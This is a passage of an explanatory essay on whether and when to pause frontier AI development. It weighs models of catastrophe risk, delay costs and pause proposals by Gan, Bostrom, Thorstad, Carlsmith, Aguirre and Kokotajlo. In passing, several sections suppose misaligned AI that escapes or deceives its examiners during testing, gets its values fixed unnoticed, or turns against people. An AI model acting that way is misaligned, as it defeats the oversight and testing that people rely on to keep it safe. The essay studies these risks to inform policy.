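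There is an exception if the laboratory's compute keeps growing during the pause. The laboratory then catches up faster and spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing. People usually worry about this compute overhang, but here it helps. The result assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. It seems plausible that rushing makes each step more dangerous, because engineers have less time to test. In that case, the faster development after a pause could raise the risk. Gan mentions this possibility but does not model it.

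### When to pause

The best time for a pause depends on how fast *w* grows and *A* shrinks. In the scenario, AI systems speed up the research on their successors and compute doubles every six months, so capability rises slowly for about a year and then steeply. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The table applies Gan's formulas to a pause with the usual amount of safety research.

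| Month in which the pause begins | Hazard still ahead (*A*) | Benefit of one month (*mA*) | Cost of one month (*w*) | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

By month 17, much of the danger that research could have prevented is in the past, and the laboratory is running a system that is very dangerous to keep running. Another month of research then lowers the risk by less than another month of running the system raises it. The net saving becomes negative just before month 16. Moving the capability-research compute to safety postpones this to month 16.7, and sending all compute to customers brings it forward to month 14.8.

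This counts against the "surgical" pause from the 2023 debate, which would start as late as developers dare. Its supporters can reply that stronger systems make better research assistants and better subjects for study, and that methods developed for weak systems may not work on strong ones. Gan tests both arguments with a 12-month pause that shifts compute from capability research to safety research. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, pausing at the start is still best. If half of all safety knowledge becomes obsolete along the way, the best time to start is month 2.1, but waiting until then gains only 0.03 percentage points over starting at once.

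Waiting is noticeably better than pausing immediately only when both assumptions hold. The best time to start is then month 9.2, when a pause lowers the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause. A pause that starts in month 13.5 lowers it by only 43.2 points, so a laboratory that aimed for the best date but paused four months late would have done better to pause immediately. In practice, nobody would know how far into the period they were. The argument for waiting is somewhat stronger if the whole period takes 36 months at full speed, because under both assumptions the best time to start is month 26, and waiting until then lowers the risk by about six points more than an immediate pause.

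A laboratory that keeps its current system running therefore has good reason to pause early if it is unsure when the danger will increase. Withdrawing the system during the pause would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing late, but *w* in Gan's model is based on the assumption that the system stays in use.

### Limiting the danger and the delay

A government might promise that the monthly hazard will never exceed some ceiling. It might also promise, for fear of a rival, that development will never fall too far behind schedule. Gan allows 12 months of delay because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. He sets the ceiling at 0.0492 per month in total, or about 1.6% for each of three companies.

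Whether the government can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is. Operating the final system without any safety knowledge would carry a state hazard of 2.82 per month, about 57 times the ceiling. To reach the ceiling, researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If the laboratory used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The government has 30 months, 18 of full-speed development and 12 of delay.

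This leaves some room for safety research to be less productive than the scenario assumes. But if its productivity is below about 0.57 (17.2/30) times the fitted value, the work takes more than 30 months. No rule can then keep both promises, so the government has to accept a higher hazard or a longer delay.

Even a productivity of 0.57 is optimistic, because it assumes that all compute goes to safety for the whole 30 months, leaving none to build the more capable systems. Gan also gives a plan that works at 0.69. The laboratory does only safety research for a year, while its compute quadruples. It can then follow its original development schedule using one eighth of its compute instead of half, with the rest going to safety. This plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, but customers get no service for 30 months. Nobody has shown whether both promises are possible between 0.57 and 0.69.

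### Fixing the schedule or fixing the danger

A rule about how a laboratory divides its compute, like a pause of fixed length, sets the finish date in advance but leaves the risk uncertain. Suppose a law limits capability research to 7.7% of compute and requires 25% for safety research. The laboratory then finishes in month 30, a year late, whether or not the safety research achieves anything. If safety research is as productive as the fitted value, the rule cuts the risk from 75% to about 16%. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the risk by 5.4 points.

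If the hazard is capped, the length of the delay is uncertain, because the laboratory has to slow down until it meets the cap. Gan simulates a laboratory that moves compute from capability research to safety whenever it slows down. Meeting the cap takes 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that productivity, and 52 months at a quarter of it. A rival one year behind would have overtaken the laboratory long before the 52 months were over.

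A ceiling on the monthly hazard can also leave the total risk high. The laboratory could obey the ceiling every month and still face a hazard of 0.0492 per month for 30 months, which adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. In the simulation at a quarter of the fitted productivity, the ceiling raises the total risk by 20 percentage points because the laboratory spends a long time just below the limit. The fixed shares of compute lower the total risk by 15 percentage points in the same simulation.

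Whether the ceiling raises or lowers the risk depends on how Gan sets the hazards. He rescales them so that the risk at full speed is 75% at every level of productivity, and the ceiling then raises the risk when productivity is halved. If he keeps the hazards fixed instead, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1%. The overlong delay appears in both cases.

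### How much to trust the numbers

The 75%, the 40%, the 18 months and the year's lead are all judgments by the AI Futures Project, and others disagree with them. In 2022 Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and in surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5% to 10%. When Gan repeats the calculation with lower risks, the minimum productivity stays at 0.57, but only because he also lowers the ceiling in proportion. The fall from 75% to 15% does not apply to someone who starts from a risk of 10%.

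Gan's model represents competition only as a fixed 12-month limit, so a rival cannot respond to a pause by speeding up or by pausing too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the risk depends on market structure, resource limits and institutions as well as technical matters. Gan's model can show what a pause would achieve if the laboratory carried it out, but not what the rest of the industry would do.

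The biggest uncertainty is the productivity of safety research, because nobody has measured how much hazard it removes. Amodei argues that today's models make such research much more productive than it was a few years ago. He may be right, but a government can't tell from this whether productivity is above or below 0.57. Inspectors would also find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. In one version of the model, a fifth of the compute meant for safety also advances capability.

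Gan ran ten versions of the model with different assumptions about safety research. In all of them, a year-long pause that moved compute into safety reduced the risk, by between 21 and 68 points. The smallest reduction came when safety research was a quarter as productive as in the main scenario. These results fairly consistently support an early pause for safety research, but they leave the size of the benefit very uncertain.

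### Could faster progress be safer?

Some economists think that people who care about long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The world passes through each level once, so the hazard from a level is its hazard rate times the time spent there, as in Gan's calculation for state hazard. Faster progress means less time at every dangerous level, so it lowers the total hazard if the world will eventually become safe and otherwise makes no difference. Stopping forever at a level with any hazard makes a catastrophe eventually certain.

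One example is a shock that returned the world to the technology of 1924. The hazard rate may well have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If such a shock happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second argument is that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more for safety. The hazard rate may therefore rise at first and later fall, as pollution does in some accounts of economic growth. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier version of the argument as accepting a higher risk per year in exchange for fewer dangerous years. The gain can be small. In an illustrative simulation with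 a hazard rate today of about 0.1% a year, humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

The two papers agree on how speed affects risk when nobody learns anything. For danger that comes from new developments, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate vary with the speed of progress to the power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time spent on a given stretch of development, so the total hazard over that stretch varies with speed to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, the total is the same at any speed, as Gan assumes for his steps. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total, and slowing down is safer even without learning. If ζ is below 1, slowing down raises the total. Faster progress could be safer even at somewhat higher values of ζ if society responds well to danger, but Trammell and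 Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates how cheaply one safety measure covers several dangers at once.

The models differ in where safety comes from. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main models, it comes from better technology or from the wealth that technology creates, so a delay postpones the safety along with the danger. In Gan's model, researchers can make progress on safety while capability stands still. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example of this kind, in which safety measures improve with time rather than with technology. The hazard rate is (1 + *t*)^(*k* − 2), where *k* determines how fast technology grows. With *k* = 0.5, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 2, so humanity has a 13.5% chance of surviving. With *k* = 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain, so humanity can survive in this example only if technology grows more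 slowly.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result concerns speeding up all technologies together. They say that holding back some, such as tools for engineering pathogens, while supporting vaccines may well reduce the risk, and they deny that they are arguing against regulating dangerous technologies. Pausing the training of frontier AI while safety research continues is closer to this example than to a general slowdown of the economy. Their result would be a strong argument against a permanent halt to all technology, but it is a much weaker one against a year-long pause spent on alignment research.

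The argument from wealth also requires people to remain in charge long enough to spend their wealth on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) objects that a transformative AI's values might become fixed before anybody noticed the danger, so the spending might never happen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that policy responds well to risk, but accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. Such a failure seems likely at a laboratory racing to build superintelligence in 18 months.

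A later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, takes this to mean that a pause "merely increases exposure time". That doesn't follow, because a positive long-run growth rate is compatible with a one-year pause. 2PM also quotes a passage from the paper saying that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments. A pause adds nothing but exposure time only if nobody learns anything during it and development afterwards is the same as it would have been without the pause.

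### The hazard rate during and after a pause

In Gan's scenario, the hazard rate is 0.0047 per month when the period begins, half of it from the current system and half from advancing to stronger ones. A pause at that point immediately removes the hazard from advancing, so the rate drops to about 0.0024. A year of ordinary safety research during the pause lowers it further, to about 0.0008. Without the pause, the rate would have risen.

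When development resumes, the step hazard returns and the hazard rate climbs in the same proportions as it would have without the pause, but at every level of capability it is only 36% as high. It ends at 0.43 per month instead of 1.20, or at about 0.13 if the laboratory moved its capability-research compute to safety during the pause. Even under the plan that devotes a year to safety and then gives it all spare compute as well, the hazard rate rises until the final system is complete. It would keep falling after a pause only if researchers reduced the danger faster than new systems increased it.

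If nobody learns anything during the pause, the hazard rate still halves when the pause begins, stays flat, and then returns to its old path when work resumes at the old pace. Such a pause passes the turning test while it lasts, but its only lasting effect is an extra year of exposure. A pause with learning also passes the persistence test, and a fall from 75% to 40% would pass the outcome test on almost any reading.

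## How much is a temporary reduction in risk worth?

A year-long pause that lowered the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40% would also postpone any benefits advanced AI might bring. To weigh the lower risk against the delay, we need to know how many years of delay a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth. The answer ranges from about five years to more than ten million, depending on what we assume about later centuries.

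The larger figure comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which begins by estimating how many potential lives would be lost through delay. A very advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, which has about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would lose the potential for more than 10 trillion lives. This seems to imply that utilitarians, who want to produce as much well-being as possible, should hurry.

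Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people today can change when space is settled only by years or decades. If a good future would last a billion years, a 1% chance of losing it is as bad as losing ten million years of it. A ten-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces existential risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

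But Bostrom is measuring reductions in the chance that humanity never reaches this future. A pause that makes this century safer is therefore worth the full ten million years per percentage point only if the danger doesn't return in later centuries.

### If every century is equally dangerous

The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how much depends on that condition. He uses a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which each century is worth *v* and carries a probability *r* of human extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the expected value of all these centuries gives

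*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the extinction risk per century, *r*, is 0.2 and each century humanity survives is worth *v*, the whole future is worth only 4*v*, because humanity will probably die out within a few centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises the total to 5*v*, and removing the risk for *N* centuries adds *Nv*. Halving the risk in every century raises the total to 9*v*, which is five times the gain from removing all of this century's risk.

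In this model, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% adds just 0.05*v*, or five years' worth of value. The table compares this with three futures in which the risk eventually falls. The last row is a version of Bostrom's billion-year future.

| Risk of extinction | Value of the future | Gain from cutting this century's risk by one point | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
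| 20% in every century | 4*v* | 0.05*v* (5 years) | *v* |
| 20% for five centuries, then 0.1% | 330*v* | 4.1*v* (about 410 years) | 83*v* |
| 20% this century, then 0.1% | 800*v* | 10*v* (1,000 years) | 200*v* |
| 20% this century, then none for a billion years | 8 million *v* | 100,000*v* (10 million years) | 2 million *v* |

The immediate reduction in risk is the same in every row, but it is worth more in the lower rows because more of the future survives to benefit from it.

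In Thorstad's model, if the risk *r* is the same in every century, a given absolute reduction this century is worth a hundred times less when *r* is 20% than when it is 0.2%. This is because humanity would still face a 20% risk in each later century, so surviving this one would not gain it much time. Many people find this result surprising because they tend to assume that reducing a risk matters more when the risk is higher.

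Thorstad also considers the possibility that later centuries will be worth more than this one, since there may be more people living better lives. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is worth 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of the number, it is worth 4.5*v*. Both figures are larger than the 0.1*v* he gets without growth, but neither is astronomical. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023), a later version of the argument, again concludes that a high estimate of existential risk greatly reduces the value of fighting it, across a range of assumptions.

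So the danger after a pause matters more than the danger during it. Suppose again that building superintelligence carries a one-time 20% risk, and that the risk afterwards falls to 0.1% a century. A ten-year delay in which nobody learns anything adds ten years of ordinary life, worth 0.1*v*, to a future worth 800*v*. Even this small gain exists only if the future has no fixed end. If the stars burn out on the same date either way, the delay only replaces ten later years with ten earlier ones.

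The delay may well do harm. If other threats to humanity's survival add up to 0.1% a year, ten years of them would reduce the expected value of the future by about 1%, or 8*v*, which is eighty times what the extra decade is worth. To make up for this, ten years of research would have to achieve a small but nonzero reduction in the risk from AI, from 20% to about 19.2%.

### Is this an unusually dangerous time?

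A temporary measure can therefore be extremely valuable if it helps humanity through a short dangerous period into a long safe one. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a dangerous period the "time of perils". In his account, civilisations discover science, quickly acquire the means to destroy themselves, and either learn to limit how they use science or perish. Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, argues in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that the next stage should be "existential security", in which existential risk is low and stays low.

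In Thorstad's calculations, the value of reducing risk this century depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how far risk falls afterward. If risk later falls to 0.1%, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is worth 16*v* if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8*v* if it lasts ten, and 0.1*v* if it lasts fifty. If risk falls only to 1%, the gain in the two-century case drops to 1.6*v*.

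Thorstad thinks a short time of perils followed by very low risk is unlikely, because the usual reasons for expecting one are weak. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how this would reduce the danger so much or so soon. Unity is one of the virtues Ord has in mind. Thorstad points out that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would enlarge the population their governments care about by at most a factor of twenty. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, so nearly all of the one-in-six total risk he estimates comes from human activity.

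Thorstad thinks the best of these arguments is that economic growth reduces risk because richer societies spend more on safety. He objects that Aschenbrenner's early version treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who fear extinction mostly fear new technologies. He also objects that safety research can itself produce dangerous technologies. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also steer one towards the Earth. Governments may also spend too little on safety, since each would prefer the others to pay for it.

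In the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader argued that a temporary peak in risk, or "time of perils", is no stranger than the alternatives. Humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, so the risk per century must have been low for most of that time. Anyone who believes it is 20% now already believes that it has recently risen sharply, and the reader saw no reason to think it much likelier to stay high than to fall again. Another participant replied that risk could follow many other patterns, including slow oscillations and rare, lasting jumps, and that several of them favour continued danger. The first reader accepted part of this but still thought it couldn't make a time of perils thousands of times less likely than the alternatives.

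A lasting fall in risk doesn't have to be likely to matter. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% per century forever. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth about 1.05*v*, or 105 years, on average. Almost all of that value comes from the less likely future.

Thorstad also leaves out the argument most relevant here, that AI itself might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He mentions this in a footnote but says the question is too complicated for his paper. If safe superintelligence is the only way to existential security, a pause delays security as well as danger, and its value comes from making superintelligence more likely to be safe when it arrives. If governments can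 achieve security another way, such as through a lasting treaty, superintelligence is less urgent. In either case, a pause followed by the same race under the same conditions belongs near the top of the table.

### The cost to people alive today

All of these calculations count future generations. Bostrom noted in 2003 that the case for patience is weaker on a "person-affecting" view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, not because it prevents new people from being born. Someone who holds it has to weigh the danger of everybody dying in a catastrophe against that of people dying of old age while they wait.

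Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to weigh the risk of developing superintelligence against the harm of delaying it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die in the world every day, and superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

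His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, average life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if

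(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so any *x* below about 97% is acceptable. The threshold is so high because the prize is 35 times as long as the life at stake. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The 97% figure only means that a very dangerous launch can be better than giving up on superintelligence forever. A short delay that makes the launch safer could still be better than launching immediately, just as a patient who would choose a desperate operation over certain death would still wait a month for a better surgeon.

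### How long would they want to wait?

Bostrom therefore adds a date to the choice. In his simplest timing model, people die at a constant rate *d* before the launch and a lower rate *d*₁ after a successful one, while research reduces the risk of a disastrous launch at a rate *g*. Life expectancy is highest if people wait until the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*d* − *d*₁)/(*d* + *g*)

and then launch. If the risk is already below *p**, they should launch immediately. Bostrom sets *d* at 1/40 and *d*₁ at 1/1,400. The table uses his formula to work out the best delay for three starting risks.

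| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Risk at launch if people wait (*p**) | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
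| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays in each column come from moderate rates of progress. When research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, waiting a year lowers a 50% risk by half a percentage point while 2.5% of the population dies, so waiting isn't worth it. When research removes 90% a year, waiting is very worthwhile at first, but little risk soon remains. At moderate rates, each year of research removes enough risk to justify the wait, and this stays true for many years.

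Bostrom then changes several assumptions. With a starting risk of 20% and research that cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, caring 3% less about each successive year lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the best delay falls to zero, because waiting postpones something much better. Assuming that people are more averse to gambling with their lives lengthens the delay again. A treatment for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would lengthen it much further. In Bostrom's example, a 90% fall in age-related decline is foreseeable within five years, and people might then wait 50 years for safer AI with a smaller chance of dying first than they face over ten years today.

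### Pausing once the system exists

Researchers can probably learn more about a dangerous system once they have it. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before anyone has AGI and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. When the pause begins, they can test AGI itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He assumes that safety progress will be very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for another year or so, slower for several years, and then very slow indefinitely.

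Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. The early safety gains are large enough to justify stopping, but once researchers have made them, the deaths that continue during the pause outweigh the benefit of extending it. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, it would sometimes be best to speed up and reach the period of rapid safety progress earlier. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

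This seems to contradict Gan's model, in which a month of pause is usually worth most near the beginning. The two disagree partly about safety research, since Bostrom assumes a sudden gain when the finished system arrives. They also describe different pauses. Gan's laboratory keeps its latest system in use, so a late pause leaves a dangerous system running. Bostrom's developers hold the system back from general use, so most deaths during the pause have the same causes as today. He does consider a doubling of the mortality rate at this point, perhaps because weaker AI has spread the ability to make biological weapons, and finds that it makes the best pause somewhat shorter. But he does not include the possibility that the finished system escapes or deceives its examiners during testing. The value of a pause at this stage therefore depends on how well the developer can contain the system.

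In another version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows at first whether the system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Developers test the system each time they reduce the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They learn little from one pass but a lot from a series of passes or failures. They do better if they launch early when the system keeps passing and wait when it keeps failing than if they fix a launch date in advance. This is an argument for a pause whose length depends on test results, provided the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

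### When to stop waiting

In 2021 Damon Binder applied similar reasoning to the survival of humanity as a whole. As Bostrom summarises his rule, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of improvement in safety equals the background hazard. Safety here means the chance of a successful launch. Suppose a year's research would reduce the risk of failure from 20% to 18%. The chance of success would rise from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, so if other existential risks are 0.1% a year, it is well worth waiting. Once the risk of failure is down to 1%, another year's research of the same quality would raise the chance of success from 99% to 99.1%. That gain is about equal to the year's other existential risks, so it is time to launch.

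It would take about 29 years to get there from a starting risk of 20%. Bostrom's simplest timing model recommended waiting eight months for the same starting risk and rate of research. The figures differ mainly because an individual is much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, combines both perspectives in one rough threshold. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He takes existential risk from sources other than AI to be about 10% over a century, or 0.1% a year. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both these deaths and the other existential risks. The lower end applies to people concerned with the survival of civilisation,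 and the upper end to those concerned only with people alive today.

He expects research to meet this threshold easily for some years, though perhaps not for decades. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, starting from 20%, the risk falls by two percentage points in the first year. The annual reduction stays above 0.75 points for about a decade and above 0.1 points for nearly thirty years.

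So Carlsmith's death rate supports a delay of about ten years for people alive today, whereas Bostrom's formula gives eight months. They differ because Bostrom simplified his model by using a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. But deaths are concentrated in old age, so the rate is far lower in the near future and higher later. The 170,000 deaths a day that he cites come to less than 0.8% of the population a year. With 0.75% in his formula, people would wait until the risk had fallen to 6% instead of 19%. This doesn't affect the 97% threshold, which depends only on the two life expectancies, but it makes the case for an early launch considerably weaker than the tables suggest.

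The same arithmetic limits how long a pause should last. Once a year's research lowers the risk by less than the year's other dangers add to it, waiting makes catastrophe more likely. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would continue a pause until there is a formal proof of safety, or who think that a 1% risk justifies a pause however slow the research is. He also warns that the other dangers could grow during a pause, especially if existing AI systems make it easier to create pathogens.

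### Objections to Bostrom's approach

The most obvious objection to Bostrom's 2026 paper is that it leaves out everyone who has not been born. Carlsmith calls this a glaring moral omission. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it out of character for Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to make people care about the distant future. Bostrom does say near the beginning that he adopts only the person-affecting view and leaves the other for later. Häggström thinks this lets him avoid responsibility, because he can argue for haste and, when challenged, say that he was only following one moral view to its conclusion. That seems a little unfair, since Bostrom had raised the question in 2003. But the choice of view largely determines the answer, so it should be stated whenever the short delays are quoted.

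Häggström is also alarmed that the model sometimes favors launching immediately at a 95% risk of disaster. It does so because a 5% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 70 years of life, more than the 40 expected without a launch. In the simplest timing model, however, this happens only if research removes less than about 0.06% of the remaining risk each year. With any reasonable rate of progress, the model favors waiting.

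His other objections are harder to answer with different numbers. Bostrom measures how long and how well people live, but people also want other things, including a future for humanity after their own deaths. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would seriously consider a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. One could claim that people are confused about what they really want. He replies that he doesn't oppose all paternalism, only the kind that risks killing everybody to give them longer lives.

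Häggström adds that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, whereas a few developers or governments would decide whether to launch superintelligence. Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch, but that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban.

Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, then under his formula a person with a 10% yearly chance of dying should accept any risk up to 48%. A healthy 20-year-old, who already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, gains almost nothing from launching early. Bostrom suggests giving extra weight to those who are worst off, which favours an earlier date. But his choice of weighting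 doesn't mean that the people whose lives are at stake agree to it.

Bostrom denies that his models support any particular policy by themselves. They assume that one person could set the launch date, which in reality nobody controls. He lists many ways an attempt to pause could backfire. For example, it might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters, exempt military projects, move the work to less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He considers a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new enforcement authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the leader's advantage at a few months, so such a pause might end before researchers finish even the first and most productive stage of their work.

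## What must happen during a pause for its effect to last?

When a pause ends, developers will probably still want to build the system they had paused work on, and may have more chips to build it with. The pause has a lasting effect only if something else has changed by then. For example, researchers might have learned how to make the system safe, or a regulator might have gained the power to block it. The main proposals for pausing or slowing AI differ in which of these changes they aim for.

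### Waiting for cleverer researchers

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, argue for an international ban on developing more advanced AI. They think even today's geniuses aren't clever enough to solve alignment. As Carlsmith describes their plan, people would enhance human intelligence during the ban, and the enhanced researchers would then work on alignment. The ban would therefore have no fixed length and would, in effect, last until these researchers succeeded.

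Carlsmith expects research by enhanced humans to take more than a decade if the enhancement relies on changing biological brains. Scientists would have to develop a method and use it to produce enhanced people, who would then have to do the research. AI could speed up the biology, but the research would still depend on a small number of human brains working at human speed. If the method worked only on embryos, the research would also have to wait for them to grow up.

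Uploading would remove the limit on speed, as in Yudkowsky's example of the fifty researchers. But Carlsmith thinks a trustworthy copy of a human brain is still far away, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem. AI systems could do much of this work too, though the ban would then have to exempt them and the chips they run on. He adds that enhanced humans might seek power for some of the same reasons AI systems might.

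It is also unclear who would decide when to end the ban. If ordinary people aren't clever enough to solve alignment, they may have trouble telling whether the enhanced researchers have solved it. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but everything would depend on that being true for alignment.

Also in 2025, Aaron Scher and several co-authors at MIRI drafted a treaty that would provide the time. Carlsmith describes it as aimed purely at halting further progress, in a scenario where the United States and China both join willingly. Such a treaty might be easier to negotiate because countries could sign it without agreeing on what the time was for. But they would have to settle that during the halt, when one country might want to resume once safety tests looked good and another might want to wait for enhanced researchers.

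### A limit with no planned end

In *Close the Gates*, the physicist Aguirre (2024) proposes indefinite limits on how much computation developers may use to train one neural network and on how fast the network may run. For comparison, he estimates that training GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP and that such a model needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to process text at human speed. He argues that people can get nearly all the benefits they want from systems below the limits, and that if some benefit requires superhuman AI, humanity can still choose to develop it "deliberately, carefully, and as a species".

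So the limit ends with a collective decision, not a research result. In a 2025 version of the proposal, summarised by Carlsmith, Aguirre proposes giving up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and developing "tool AI" instead. If tools provided most of what people wanted from AI, this limit might be easier to sustain than other pauses, because there would be less incentive to race for anything stronger.

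Carlsmith thinks people will have to give up more than Aguirre hopes. Carlsmith regards tool AI as a temporary stage, because a permanent limit would need permanent enforcement, and losing the main benefits of superintelligence forever could itself be a catastrophe. Some politicians are willing to accept that loss. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

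Aguirre's own forecasts suggest that a limit on training compute would not be enough. He lists abilities that AI systems lacked in 2024 and estimates how each is likely to reach a high human level. For agency, the ability to pursue goals through planned actions, he gives only a 5% chance to larger versions of existing models and 90% to combining these models with other known techniques. For reasoning, the figures are 10% and 85%. Developers could therefore make a model much more dangerous without training a bigger one. Aguirre seems aware of this, since he also proposes the limit on speed and says other limits will probably be necessary.

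### A decade with AI researchers

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project present their plan as a scenario in which the United States and China agree to prevent AI systems from improving their successors at runaway speed. Research continues more slowly until AI outperforms top human experts in the mid-2030s, then pauses. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

During the pause, aligned AI systems are supposed to do much of the alignment research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that humans alone would probably need more than a decade to solve the problem, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed might plausibly solve it in a few years. If they don't, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely. Each country regulates its own companies and lets other countries verify what those companies are doing,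 so no single world regulator decides when to resume.

Two other parts of the plan are meant to change the situation permanently. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so outsiders could find unsafe practices and see which values developers were putting into the models. Rivals would be able to catch up, which Kokotajlo counts as a benefit because he doesn't want a few companies to control all the most capable AI.

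The other part deals with overhang. If the deal collapsed after some years, countries might resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much compute. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so it grows tenfold in about 20 months and a hundredfold in about 40. Kokotajlo therefore wants countries to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down, which would return everybody roughly to where they started. This would prevent a failed pause from making the later race faster, but it wouldn't make that race safer than the original.

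Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A. Under current conditions, he thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn against people. If he is right about both, the plan easily passes the outcome test. But he and his co-authors give something like Plan A only a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and he doesn't expect people to solve alignment in time.

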